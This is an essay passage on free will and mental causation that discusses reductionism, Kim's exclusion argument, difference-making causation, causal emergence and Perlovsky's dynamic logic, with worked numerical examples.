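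Neuroscientists have made some progress in linking decisions to the activity of nerve cells. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, describe work by Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech, who recorded single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program matched the neurons' average firing rates with the monkeys' intentions. From the rates alone, it predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 12.5 percent for guessing. This result is impressive, but it links reaching plans to firing rates only statistically, and it would not tell anyone which molecular state to look for in a guest who has yet to choose a drink.

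### Pegs, money and pain

In the 1960s and 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that the obstacle to a bridge law was deeper than the immaturity of neuroscience, because one mental state can have many different physical realizations. Putnam's example was pain, which animals with very different nervous systems seem to share. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, quote a more radical suggestion by Terence Horgan that, for all we know, the same belief or desire could have many different realizations in one person's brain at a single moment. Something similar happens on a small scale in Andersen's monkeys, where very different sequences of impulses can add up to the same firing rate, and so to the same intention.

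Putnam used a wooden peg to argue that explanations in terms of particles can leave out what matters. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through a square hole an inch wide but not through a round hole of the same width. One explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's diagonal is too long for the round hole. In principle, someone could instead calculate the path of every particle in the peg. But that calculation would apply only to this peg, whereas the geometrical explanation covers pegs of wood, steel or ice.

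Fodor was more concerned with laws, and used money as his example. Economists have a law that bad money drives out good, because people spend their debased coins and hoard the others. Silver discs, printed paper and shells have all served as money, so a physical definition of money would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Fodor argued that physics has no laws about such a collection, and that a statement linking it to money would not be a law either. If preferences are like money in this respect, psychology has laws that cannot be reduced to those of a more basic science.

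Reductionists have several replies. Butterfield thinks Elliott Sober refuted the whole argument in 1999. Sober answered the peg example by saying that a good explanation in terms of shape does not make the explanation in terms of particles false. He answered the money example by saying that a list of realizations does not prevent a derivation. Suppose a preference for tea has a thousand possible realizations, and physics shows that each one leads to reaching for the tea. It follows that anyone who prefers tea will reach for it. Sober asked whether we would call a law inexplicable because its derivation is "peppered with the word 'or'".

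This seems right about derivation. It is less clear that a thousand separate derivations would *explain* why people who like tea take tea, since they would leave out what the cases have in common. Butterfield himself illustrates the difference with fitness. Very different things make a cockroach and a daffodil fit, and to understand fitness we need the theory of natural selection as well as theories of cockroaches and daffodils. He accepts that higher sciences have their own laws and explanations, and denies only that this is a reason to think them irreducible.

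Another reply is to reduce one species or structure at a time. Temperature has many realizations too. In a solid, atoms vibrate around fixed positions, and even the radiation inside an empty oven has a temperature, but nobody concludes that the reduction for gases has failed. There could be one bridge law for preferences in humans and another for preferences in octopuses. But if Horgan's suggestion is true and the realizations vary from person to person and from minute to minute, each bridge law would cover too few cases to be useful for predicting the next one.

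Jaegwon Kim proposed a form of reduction that needs no such law as a separate premise. The first step is to define a state by its causes and effects. To be locked, for instance, is to be in whatever condition keeps a door shut until someone uses the right key or combination. The second step is to find what plays this role in a particular case, such as a bolt or a row of pins, and the third is to explain how it does so. By this method, the guest's preference is whatever state in her results from pleasant experiences of tea and makes her reach for it when she has a choice. Neuroscientists would have to find that state in her brain and explain how it moves her arm. Kim thought this would work for beliefs and desires but not for the felt quality of experiences, such as how tea tastes. No one has done it for a preference like hers, though the argument from multiple realizability does not rule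 it out.

### Irreducible but still fixed

Even if all these replies fail and nobody ever derives a decision from physics, the molecules could still determine every decision. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) treats supervenience as a mathematical function that assigns exactly one mental state to each brain state. Multiple realizability then means only that the function is many-to-one, so it can assign the same mental state, such as "prefers tea", to many brain states.

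Butterfield points out that supervenience is what we get from Nagel's reduction if we allow infinitely long definitions. But a million-page definition would be as useless to a scientist as an infinite one, and our inability to write a definition down does not tell us which kind it is. By Beth's theorem in logic, under certain conditions, a finite definition exists whenever the basic terms fix the higher ones. So people who say that decisions are irreducible may mean that no derivation exists, or only that none is short enough to follow. Our evidence is that nobody has produced one, which supports only the second, weaker claim.

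Conway's Game of Life is a simple case. It is a grid of squares that switch on or off at each tick according to how many of their neighbors are on. Some groups of squares, such as "gliders", travel across the grid, and people who study the game have worked out laws about how they collide. Deriving some of these higher-level laws square by square would take so long that Butterfield thinks you would be mad to try. Yet the rule for single squares fixes everything that happens on the grid, so we would not say that a glider could have turned left.

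In the 1920s, C. D. Broad considered forces that appear only when many particles are arranged in a certain way, and that nobody could calculate from the forces between pairs. If brains had such forces, the ordinary laws for pairs of particles would not settle what a person does. Butterfield sees no sign of them in chemistry, though one philosopher has suggested that they explain the shapes of molecules. Butterfield also thinks that if physicists had found any, they would have written equations for them and called them physics. And if a law about whole brains determined the guest's choice, she would not obviously be any freer.

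Irreducibility alone therefore does nothing for free will, since the argument from atoms never needed anyone to derive the guest's choice.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Irreducibility may even make things worse. Free will includes control over what one does, and the guest controls her arm only if her decision has some effect on it. Kim argued that an irreducible decision would have no effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental states depend entirely on physical states without being identical to them. Applied to the guest, the argument goes as follows:

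1. **Distinctness.** Her decision is not identical with any physical state. (This is the view that Kim wants to refute.)
2. **Supervenience.** Her decision depends on a physical state of her brain, which guarantees that she has made it.
3. **Closure.** Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of her arm therefore has one, and the obvious candidate is that same brain state.
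4. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins' bullets hit a man's heart at the same instant.
5. Human actions are not all coincidences of this kind.
6. Therefore, her decision does not cause her arm to move.

The same reasoning applies to whether her decision causes a later thought, such as expecting a good night's sleep. That thought has its own basis in the brain, and an earlier brain state is already sufficient for it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will, distinguishes two kinds of determination here. Microphysical events determine later ones "horizontally", and at each moment they determine the higher-level facts "vertically", so a higher-level cause seems to have nothing left to determine.

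*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains that Kim took it as obvious that what we think and feel makes a difference, so he rejected the first step instead of concluding that decisions are powerless. If the decision is the brain state, the two do not compete as causes. If Kim is right, decisions can affect what we do only if they are reducible, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to defend free will by showing that reduction fails.

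This argument is so general that we should be suspicious of it. It also applies to a video player on a computer, whose program depends on electrical events in the chips, and to nerve cells, which depend on their molecules. If only the lower level causes anything, then neurons cause nothing either, and all causation happens at the lowest level of physics. Some physicists think there may be no lowest level, in which case there would be no causation anywhere. Ned Block called this the problem of causal drainage. A reductionist can avoid it by saying that a neuron's state is identical with the state of its molecules, but will then need such an identity at every level.

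### The pigeon and the red target

Many of Kim's critics reject the fourth step, often starting with Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon is shown a crimson target and pecks. The crimson color was sufficient for her to peck, since everything crimson is red. But if we say that she pecked *because it was crimson*, we wrongly suggest that she would have ignored a scarlet target. The target's redness made the difference, since she would have pecked at any shade of red.

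List and Menzies turn this into a definition, which fits a family of theories of causation including James Woodward's, where a cause is something one could change in order to change the effect. Something makes a difference to an effect if two conditions hold in all relevantly similar situations:

- whenever it is present, the effect occurs;
- whenever it is absent, the effect does not occur.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "At least 150 milligrams" satisfies both conditions. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first, because patients who take 100 stay ill. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because patients who take 200 also recover.

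The guest's decision made a difference to whether she took tea, but the exact state of her molecules at the time did not, although it was sufficient for her to take it. If she had not decided on tea, she would not have taken it. If her molecules had been in a slightly different state, with one sodium ion a little to the left, she would still have decided on tea and taken it. List and Menzies call this *downward exclusion*, because here the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

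A decision causes an act, and its physical realization does not, when two conditions hold. The decision must make a difference to the act, and the act must still be possible if the decision had a different physical realization in otherwise similar circumstances. If any other realization would have prevented the act, the decision and its realization are both causes. A higher-level state that is too unspecific is not a cause. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (Jäger 2021) gives the example of someone who waves for a taxi. The bare fact that he intends to wave does not make the difference, because he might have been intending to wave to a friend. On this view, science has to determine which case applies, so nobody can establish by philosophical argument alone that brain states exclude decisions as causes.

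Butterfield reports a similar reply by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. To test whether a decision affects an act, we change the decision and see what happens to the act. Kim's argument seems to require changing the decision while holding the underlying brain state fixed. That is impossible if the brain state guarantees the decision, so this test cannot show that the decision has no effect.

### What the critics say

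In Jäger's counterexample to the definition, the scientists have only two disks in their box, one crimson and one blue. They pull out the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore satisfies both conditions, although it is no more relevant to the pigeon than before. Whether it counts as a cause should not depend on which other disk was in the box. Jäger's remedy is to ask what would have happened if the disk had been red without being crimson. This gives the intended result and still allows a higher-level property to count as the cause instead of a lower-level one. It also makes a version of the exclusion principle true, contrary to what List and Menzies say, but that version does not favor lower-level causes.

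McDonnell (2016) is more hostile, and argues that nobody should try to rescue mental causes by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, as Yablo does. Bermúdez and Cahen attack from another side. If the guest's brain state did not cause her arm to move, then a physical event had no physical cause, which contradicts closure, and closure was the main reason to be a physicalist. They consider three ways out:

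- Menzies could accept that closure is false, but they think no physicalist can live with this.
- He could weaken closure, so that every physical event needs only a sufficient physical *condition*, whether or not we call that condition a cause. In that case, they argue, either we must go outside physics to explain the movement of an arm, or we must accept explanations that cite something without which the event would have happened anyway.
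- He could say that the exact realization of a decision always matters. But then similar situations would offer no alternative realizations, and multiple realizability was the main reason to distinguish decisions from brain states.

The second option seems easier to accept than they suggest. If every arm movement has a sufficient physical condition, no soul is interfering with the molecules, and that is most of what physicalists care about. We would have to accept that the most informative explanation of an arm movement sometimes mentions an intention and not a neuron, but people who use a peg's shape to explain why it doesn't fit a hole already accept something like this. Menzies himself later agreed that physical effects need not always have physical difference-makers.

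Much of the dispute comes from two ideas of what a cause is. Kim thought of causes as producing their effects, as one billiard ball pushes another, and it is hard to see how a decision could push an arm if the molecules are already doing all the pushing. List and Menzies think of causes as the things an effect depends on. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, go further and argue that physics does not describe causes at all. Its laws describe how one state follows another, without marking one variable as the cause and another as the effect, so the claim that only physical things are causes does not follow from physics. Their model has separate laws for a whole system and for its parts, and the whole regulates the parts by feedback. They require that the model also have a purely physical description in which each physical state determines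 the next.

The difference-making reply is a good answer to the worry that decisions have no effect on what people do. The guest has control in the sense that what she does depends on what she decides. But when List and Menzies describe the case, they rely on the claim that her molecular state was sufficient for the decision, so the reply does not resolve the worry about determinism.

### Counting the bits

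The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that higher levels can have *more* causal power than the levels below them, which he calls causal emergence. He measures the surplus using effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and observes the state that follows. The effective information is the number of bits she learns about the next state from knowing which state she set. *A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025) uses a modified form of this measure.

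A hypothetical system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves at random to A, B or C, each with a probability of one third. From D, it always stays in D. If an experimenter sets all four states equally often, each is also equally likely to come next, which makes two bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state she set removes all the uncertainty if it was D, but otherwise leaves three equal possibilities, or 1.58 bits. That happens three quarters of the time, so on average 1.19 bits remain. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. If A, B and C are grouped as "tea" and D is called "coffee", tea always leads to tea and coffee to coffee. When the experimenter sets these two states equally often, the effective information is one bit. The coarser description scores higher because it leaves out the random movement among A, B and C.

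Chen finds the same pattern in a simulated magnet of 64 by 64 spins, each pointing up or down. Single spins give about 0.03 bits, blocks of 16 by 16 give 1.46, and blocks of 32 by 32 give 1.08. Averaging over a block removes the noise of the individual spins, but a very large block is too slow to respond as a whole in one time step.

Critics doubt that the extra bits are extra causal power. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the theorist, not the system, supplies the even distribution over states. In the four-state example, setting "tea" and "coffee" equally often means setting D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. If we set the four detailed states with those frequencies, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remain once we know the current state. The effective information at the detailed level is then also one bit, so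 the higher level loses its advantage even though the system hasn't changed.

A grouping can also score higher than the detailed description only if the lower-level laws involve randomness or lead from two states to the same one. If the four states always led to four different states, the detailed description would score two bits, the most that four states can give, and any grouping would score less. The same is true of any closed system with finitely many states whose laws are deterministic and never lead from two states to the same one. Hoel's measure may still be a useful guide to the scale at which scientists should study a brain, which is noisy and open to its surroundings. But it could not show that people escape from deterministic laws, because the complete description of a world with such laws would always score highest.

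### Biological accounts of agency

Biologists who defend free will often begin with what organisms are for. In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that living things became agents through evolution. A bacterium swims toward food because its ancestors survived by doing so, and in that sense it already acts for a reason. Animals with nervous systems can also remember, predict and compare possible actions. Mitchell does not think the physics of an organism's parts settles what it will do. He thinks organisms have learned to use the randomness in their brains, so that possible actions come to mind partly by chance and the organism chooses among them according to its goals.

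If this is right, the guest's goals and memories help to determine what happens, and chance only supplies some of the options. Chance is better placed there than at the final moment of choice, where it would threaten her control. But if her goals then settle which option she chooses, the only random part is which options occur to her, and she does not control that. Like Jane planning her vacation, she could weigh her options equally well in a deterministic world. And if chance also affects which option she chooses, it would again threaten her control.

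In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) makes a similar complaint about theories that get alternatives from noise, and wants an account in which the brain generates its alternatives deterministically. He defines "free will" in his own way, as a form of control that comes in degrees and has six parts, most of which are easy to recognize in the guest.

| Capacity | What it might be in the guest |
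|---|---|
| Active decoupling | She can think about tonight while looking at the pots |
| Endogenous drive | She has needs of her own, such as sleep |
| Leeway | She generates several options from her own memory |
| Normative self-governance | She takes account of what a polite guest would do, and can revise the norm |
| Diachronic integrity | She keeps to last week's resolution to sleep better |
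| Experiential ownership | She recognizes the choice as hers |

Verschure proposes that all six are necessary and that each fails in its own way. Without diachronic integrity, for example, the smell of coffee would be enough to end the resolution. He uses the same list to assess current AI systems and argues that they lack a drive of their own because people supply their goals.

Verschure accepts that the brain is deterministic in the relevant respects, so he has to address the Consequence Argument. He writes that his account reframes it without defeating it. On his view, the agent's "unique learning history, not its microphysical substrate" makes the difference to an action. This resembles List and Menzies's claim about intentions and is plausible in the same way. If the guest had never lain awake after an afternoon coffee, she might have chosen differently, whereas moving one ion would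 not have changed her choice. But her learning history also consists of physical events, and if determinism is true, the distant past fixed those as well. Verschure describes in useful detail what a person has that a leaf in the wind lacks. A compatibilist could adopt this description as an account of control, but an incompatibilist would still ask whether the guest, with exactly that history, could have taken the coffee.

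### Nothing but the parts and their interactions

Rizi's view of emergence is much more modest than Hoel's or Mitchell's. He argues that a property is emergent when a description that omits most microscopic detail still predicts well, as temperature does. This is *weak* emergence. *Strong* emergence would mean that a higher level follows its own fundamental laws, which might conflict with those of physics. Rizi thinks that invoking strong emergence for consciousness or society abandons the scientific method, because any scientific explanation must refer to a system's components and their interactions.

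Taken literally, this rule is too strict, as Rizi's own examples show. He says an economist can explain a financial crisis without mentioning atoms. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, similarly holds that each level has its own entities and concepts, and that scientists can understand what happens within one level without referring to the others. Nobody would explain what makes a novel a romance by talking about the alphabet. Rizi's rule is more convincing as a claim about what exists. However we explain the crisis, it was produced entirely by people, whose actions were produced entirely by their parts interacting with one another and with the world.

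Reduction is compatible with one kind of top-down causation. The walls of a container affect how the gas molecules inside it move, and McKenzie points out that pushing in a piston raises the molecules' average energy. In both cases, the large object influences the small ones through collisions between molecules that obey the ordinary laws. If a decision is a large and highly organized arrangement of molecules in the brain, it could guide the molecules of an arm in the same way.

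Mitchell's account can be read either way. If the guest's goals influence her neurons only because those goals consist in how her brain is organized, that organization is part of the physical situation and helps set the probabilities of what happens next. Rizi could accept that. If her goals are supposed to tip events that the complete physical situation leaves to chance, the results over many decisions should depart from the probabilities that physics gives. That would be strong emergence, which experiments could in principle detect, but none has found such a departure in a brain.

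## How vague representations become crisp in Perlovsky's model

Perlovsky's reply to the argument from atoms depends on how the mind works, which he models mathematically with dynamic logic. He does not look for anything in the brain that breaks the laws of physics. He and his colleagues have published the equations, so readers can work through a simple case by hand to check how vague representations become crisp.

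The name "dynamic logic" is slightly misleading, because logicians also use it for formal languages that can express actions, such as the steps of a computer program. Kovalerchuk, Perlovsky and Wheeler (2010), in *Modeling of Phenomena and Dynamic Logic of Phenomena*, explain that their dynamic logic instead describes how models change as they learn from data. The process below is a learning algorithm, with no rules for deducing one statement from another.

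### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose the guest looks around her host's living room. Her eyes send signals to her visual cortex, and so do her memories of teapots and chairs. Perlovsky calls these bottom-up and top-down signals, and he thinks she perceives the teapot when the two match. To work out which bottom-up signals come from the teapot, her brain needs a good model of how it looks in this light and from this angle. But to form that model, her brain needs to know which signals come from the teapot. Dynamic logic starts with a poor model and a poor guess about which signals come from the teapot, and uses each to improve the other.

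Perlovsky and Ilin (2010), in *Grounded Symbols in the Brain*, set out the equations for a child who can already recognize objects and is learning to recognize situations, such as an office or a playground. Each input lists the objects that the child sees on one occasion. Each model is a list of probabilities, one for each object. The symbols are:

- **n** numbers the inputs, from 1 to N.
- **m** numbers the models, from 1 to M.
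- **i** numbers the objects.
- **xₙᵢ** is 1 if object i is present in input n, and 0 if it is absent.
- **pₘᵢ** is the probability, according to model m, that object i is present.
- **r(m)** is the share of all the inputs that belong to model m.
- **l(n|m)** is the fit of model m to input n.
- **f(m|n)** is the association weight, which measures how strongly input n belongs to model m compared with the other models.
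- **L** is the total similarity between all the models and all the inputs.

Π means "multiply together" and Σ means "add up". The algorithm then goes like this:

1. **Start vague.** Set every pₘᵢ near 0.5, so that each model partly fits almost anything.
2. **Compute the fits.** l(n|m) = Πᵢ pₘᵢ^(xₙᵢ) × (1 − pₘᵢ)^(1 − xₙᵢ). In words, take the model's probability for each object that is present, take one minus its probability for each object that is absent, and multiply them all together.
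3. **Compute the association weights.** f(m|n) = r(m) l(n|m) / Σₖ r(k) l(n|k), where k runs over all the models. For each input, the weights add up to one.
4. **Update the models.** pₘᵢ = Σₙ f(m|n) xₙᵢ / Σₙ f(m|n). The new probability of an object is its average presence across the inputs, and inputs that belong more strongly to the model count for more. The new share of each model is r(m) = (1/N) Σₙ f(m|n).
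5. **Check the total similarity.** L = Πₙ Σₘ r(m) l(n|m). If it has gone up, return to step 2. If it has stopped rising, stop.

The starting values and the rule for r come from Perlovsky (2016), in *Physics of the Mind*, and the other equations come from Perlovsky and Ilin. The output is a set of improved models, along with weights that assign each input to one of them. Perlovsky and Ilin define an association as crisp if f is 0 or 1, and vague to some degree if f is in between. An association can be crisp even if some values of p are between 0 and 1. For example, we could be certain that a room is an office even if half of all offices contain a potted plant and half don't.

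### Four rooms and two models

Suppose the child knows only two objects, desks and bookshelves, and sees four rooms. Two rooms contain both objects, so their lists are (1, 1). The other two contain neither, so their lists are (0, 0). The child has two models with equal shares, so r is 1/2 for each. Model A gives each object a probability of 0.6, and model B gives each a probability of 0.4. Neither model represents a particular kind of room yet.

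For a room with both objects, A's fit is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B's is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The equal shares cancel, so A's association weight is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, and B's is about 0.31. For a room with neither object, the weights are reversed. A's new probability for a desk is the weighted average over the four rooms, (0.69 + 0.69 + 0 + 0) / (0.69 + 0.69 + 0.31 + 0.31), or 0.69. The calculation for bookshelves is the same, and B's probabilities fall to 0.31. Each model still has half the total weight, so the shares do not change. Repeating these steps gives the following values.

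| Updates so far | A's probability for each object | B's probability for each object | A's weight for a room with both | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.692 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.835 | 0.0068 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.165 | 0.962 | 0.0172 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.998 | 0.0463 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.0617 |

After four updates, A is a model of rooms with a desk and a bookshelf, and B is a model of rooms without them. The total similarity is close to 0.0625, its maximum for these inputs. The change speeds up because each update squares A's odds of a desk, which start at 1.5 (3 to 2) and rise to 2.25, then to about 5, 26 and 657.

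Every number in the table follows from the row above by a fixed rule, with no randomness. The starting values determine which kind of room each model comes to represent. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.4, B becomes the model of furnished rooms. If both models start at exactly 0.5, they fit every room equally well and neither ever changes. But a slight difference is enough to separate them. If A starts at 0.51 and B at 0.49, A needs seven updates instead of four to pass 0.99.

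The models are also vague in a special sense. A's weight of 0.692 means that a furnished room belongs to A only partly, but the number itself is exact, and what the algorithm does with it next is precisely defined.

### Two older methods

Statisticians know this calculation as expectation-maximization, a method that Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described in general form in 1977. Among other things, it can fit mixture models, which treat data as coming from several sources when nobody knows which item came from which source. The method alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability that each item came from each source, given the current guesses about the sources. The second uses these probabilities as weights to improve the guesses. When each item is a list of things present or absent, these are exactly steps 3 and 4 above.

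The equations in this version of dynamic logic were already standard, so it is hard to accept it as "a fundamental and revolutionary improvement in mathematics", as Perlovsky and Ilin call dynamic logic. They do say that the association weights are not probabilities while the models are still wrong, but a statistician would compute the same numbers and call them the probabilities one would get if the current models were right.

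The comparison also explains how the process avoids an impossible search. There are 2⁴, or 16, ways to assign four rooms to two models, and with realistic numbers of inputs there are soon too many for any computer to check. *Learning in brain and machine* (Perlovsky, 2013) says vagueness avoids this problem because a vague state corresponds to many objects at once, so their combinations don't have to be considered. This is true, but the algebra behind it is ordinary. The total similarity is a product of four sums with two terms each. Multiplying it out would give one term for each of the 16 assignments, but we can calculate it without doing so.

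Expectation-maximization never lowers the total similarity, but it can stop before reaching the highest possible value. For example, if it starts at exactly 0.5, the similarity stays at 0.0039. Perlovsky and Ilin refer to a proof that dynamic logic converges, but convergence alone does not show that it reaches the best answer.

Annealing methods are named after the slow cooling of hot metal. In simulated annealing, a program makes random changes to its current answer and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less often as an artificial "temperature" falls. Dynamic logic makes no random changes, so it is more like deterministic annealing, which replaces each fit l with l^(1/T), where T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights more equal, and the programmer lowers the temperature on a schedule.

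In the example of the four rooms, a temperature of exactly 2 would keep the models at 0.6 and 0.4. A higher temperature would move them back together toward 0.5, and a lower one would separate them. At a temperature of 1, the calculation is the same as in the table. Dynamic logic has no separate temperature to lower. The weights are vague because the models are vague, and they sharpen as the models improve. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe this as matching the uncertainty of the test for a good fit to the uncertainty of the model. Other mixture models share this convenient feature. When a program estimates the width of a bell curve from data, the curve starts wide and narrows without a schedule.

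One can even describe a version of the process in classical logic. *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues, 2011) replaces the models with if-then rules, each with a probability. The learning step replaces a rule with a more specific and more probable one, and repeats until no such rule exists. The paper uses this method to approximate how a radiologist diagnoses breast cancer. One rule the method found was that a case is malignant if the patient has more than 30 calcifications, with a volume of more than 5 cubic centimeters and a moderate density. Perlovsky co-authored the paper, so he presumably accepts that classical logic can describe a process that starts out vague.

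### Smiles and frowns in noise

Perlovsky's usual demonstration is a picture of 100 by 100 points that contains three curved lines, which he calls "smile" and "frown" patterns. Random noise about three times as strong as the signal covers the curves, so a person cannot see them.

For this task, the models are shapes with adjustable parameters instead of lists of probabilities. Some are round blobs, some are parabolas, and one stands for the noise. Let Sₘ be the parameters of model m, such as its position, size and curvature, and let t be the internal time of the process. In condensed form, the rule that Perlovsky and Ilin use for changing the parameters is:

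dSₘ/dt = Σₙ f(m|n) × ∂ ln l(n|m)/∂Sₘ

The last part of the formula gives the direction in which changing the parameters would most improve the model's fit to point n. The formula adds up these directions over all the points, giving more weight to points that belong more strongly to the model. This sum is also the slope of the logarithm of the total similarity, so the process always moves toward greater total similarity.

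The program begins with one large, vague blob. After some steps it replaces the blob with several and finds that three fit best. The blobs then shrink and move toward the hidden curves. By the seventeenth iteration they are close enough for the program to detect that parabolas would fit better, and it switches to those. It stops after 21 iterations, when the similarity no longer rises, with three curves much like the true ones. The process takes about 10⁹ operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Checking every possible way to assign the points to five models would mean checking 5^10,000 possibilities, a number with almost 7,000 digits.

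Perlovsky says that standard methods need a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise, so his improvement is about a hundredfold. Perlovsky and Ilin add that tests on tens of thousands of varied examples showed this was an average result, not a lucky one. They expect the method to fail if the noise is ten times stronger.

The result is impressive, but the programmers specified in advance that the shapes were blobs and parabolas. The program had to find only how many there were, where they were and how they curved. Checking every assignment is also a weak baseline, because expectation-maximization does not do that either. A comparison with other mixture-fitting methods given the same shapes would be more useful, but Perlovsky and Ilin do not report one.

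### From chairs to a system of education

Perlovsky thinks the mind repeats this process at many levels. The lowest level represents features, such as edges and colors. The next represents objects made up of those features, such as a chair, a desk, a computer and a book. The level above unites these objects into a situation, such as a professor's office. Offices are in turn part of a university, and universities are part of a system of education. Perlovsky thinks the mind uses the representations at the top to try to make sense of a person's whole life, and that people experience them as life's meaning and purpose. He calls the levels a hierarchy for simplicity, but admits that the brain is not a strict one, since signals also cross between levels.

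The same equations apply between any two neighboring levels. The lower level's output is the higher level's input, so a recognized chair becomes an xₙᵢ with a value of 1 in the model of an office. The higher level can start before the lower one finishes, because x can also take values between 0 and 1 while the recognition of the chair is still uncertain. A relation such as "to the left of" can go into the list as if it were another object.

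Perlovsky and Ilin tested the move from objects to situations in a simulation with 1,000 kinds of object. They made up ten situations, each with ten essential objects, and generated 800 scenes of each situation, adding 40 random objects to every scene. They shuffled these 8,000 scenes with 8,000 more that contained only random objects, then gave the program 20 models with random starting values, plus one for random scenes. After three steps, ten of the 20 models matched the ten situations, and the probabilities in the other ten had fallen to low, more or less random values.

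So the method can find an office among a lot of clutter if the data are good enough. The simulation's data were very good, because each situation's essential objects were present in all 800 of its scenes, while real offices sometimes have no bookshelf. The program also had all the scenes at once, although Perlovsky and Ilin say that the method can handle them one at a time. It ran for ten steps, until the average error, measured against the true probabilities, had fallen to 0.05. A child would not know those probabilities and would have to stop when the total similarity stopped rising.

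### Why higher levels are supposed to be vaguer

The hierarchy matters to Perlovsky's view of free will because he thinks representations become vaguer toward the top. He starts from a simple experiment. If you look at an object, then close your eyes and imagine it, the imagined object is less clear and detailed than the one you saw. Perlovsky concludes that even the representations of everyday objects in memory are vague and become crisp only when they meet signals from the eyes.

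Perlovsky expects the representation of an office to be vaguer than the vague representations of objects that make it up, and the representation of a university to be vaguer still. Looking at a chair makes its representation crisp, but this can't happen with higher concepts such as "law" or "rationality", because we cannot see them. Perlovsky and Ilin (2012), in *Brain. Conscious and Unconscious Mechanisms of Cognition, Emotions, and Language*, add that people learn such concepts without ever having enough experience to pick them out by statistics alone, which is how the program picked out its ten situations.

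This last reason is the strongest. The equations do not imply that vagueness accumulates from one level to the next, though the idea is plausible. In the example of the four rooms, each object favored model A by odds of 3 to 2, but the two together favored it by 9 to 4. Ten such objects would favor it by more than 57 to 1. So we can be fairly sure that a room is an office while being unsure about every object in it. Whether a higher level is vaguer or crisper than the one below depends on how many clues it combines and how well they agree.

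Some very abstract concepts are crisp. Every whole number greater than one is either prime or not, with no borderline cases. "University" is more abstract than "heap", but in many countries the law defines exactly which institutions are universities, while nobody can say how many grains make a heap. A concept can apply to many different things without being vague. Perlovsky's claim is more convincing for concepts like justice or the meaning of life, where people disagree about cases even when they know all the facts.

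Perlovsky also thinks that higher representations are less conscious. In an earlier paper, *Physics of the mind* (2010), he describes dynamic logic as a process from vague to crisp and from unconscious to conscious, or at least from less to more conscious. He says we are aware only of the final states, which are crisp and nearly logical, and so we mistakenly think that our minds work by logic throughout. Perlovsky and Ilin appeal to brain imaging for the link between crispness and consciousness, which is not in the equations. Model A became almost perfectly crisp in four updates, but nobody would suppose that it became conscious. The conclusion that we are never fully conscious of representations near the top therefore depends on two claims, that these representations never become fully crisp and that only crisp representations are conscious.

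### Where people feel free

According to Perlovsky, people do not experience free will at the bottom of this hierarchy. They don't feel free when they see a color, which is a feature in the model, but they do feel free to rearrange an office, which is a situation, at least two levels higher. The idea of free will is more abstract than either, and he places it higher still.

This fits most people's experience. The guest cannot decide to see a brown teapot as green, but it seems to her that she can decide whether to have tea. Perlovsky and Ilin go much further in their 2012 paper. They say that dynamic logic resolves the old difficulty of free will by connecting conscious and unconscious states, and that the past difficulties were difficulties of logic. The paper does not explain how this connection gives people control over what they do.

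The same fixed rule updates the models at every level, from features to offices. Perlovsky's "knowledge instinct" is the drive to improve the fit between representations and the world, which he models as a drive to increase L. He says in the 2010 *Physics of the mind* that this inborn mechanism "does not depend on our will". So the guest does not choose to run the process by which her brain works out that someone is offering her a drink, just as she does not choose to see brown.

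Perlovsky and Ilin call the final associations, which have values of 0 or 1, "logical decisions", but these decisions are classifications. The programs described above sort points into curves and scenes into situations, and neither program chooses between actions. Perlovsky says that people also have behavioral concepts, which work like the other kind but govern what we do, and that the same mechanism can produce plans. Applying this to the guest would require a model in which vague plans for tea and for coffee compete until one becomes crisp and moves her arm. One could probably build it with the same equations, but its choice would then follow from its inputs and starting values, as the result for the four rooms did.

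### Language and the appearance of clarity

Perlovsky proposes two parallel hierarchies, one for language and one for cognition, to explain why we can talk so easily about abstract ideas even if they are vague. Each representation has a language part and a cognitive part, joined by a neural connection that exists from birth. The language part of "chair" models the word and how people use it, while the cognitive part models chairs. In a newborn, both are nearly empty placeholders.

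The language part develops faster than the cognitive part. Children hear ready-made words and phrases in other people's speech, from concrete ones like "book" to abstract ones like "justice", and by the age of five or seven they can talk about much of what people in their culture talk about. But examples of justice don't come ready-made in the world, so the cognitive part has to develop slowly through experience, and may never become crisp. Perlovsky's example is that small children can talk about good guys and bad guys, but nobody, even at 80, can apply these ideas to real people without making mistakes.

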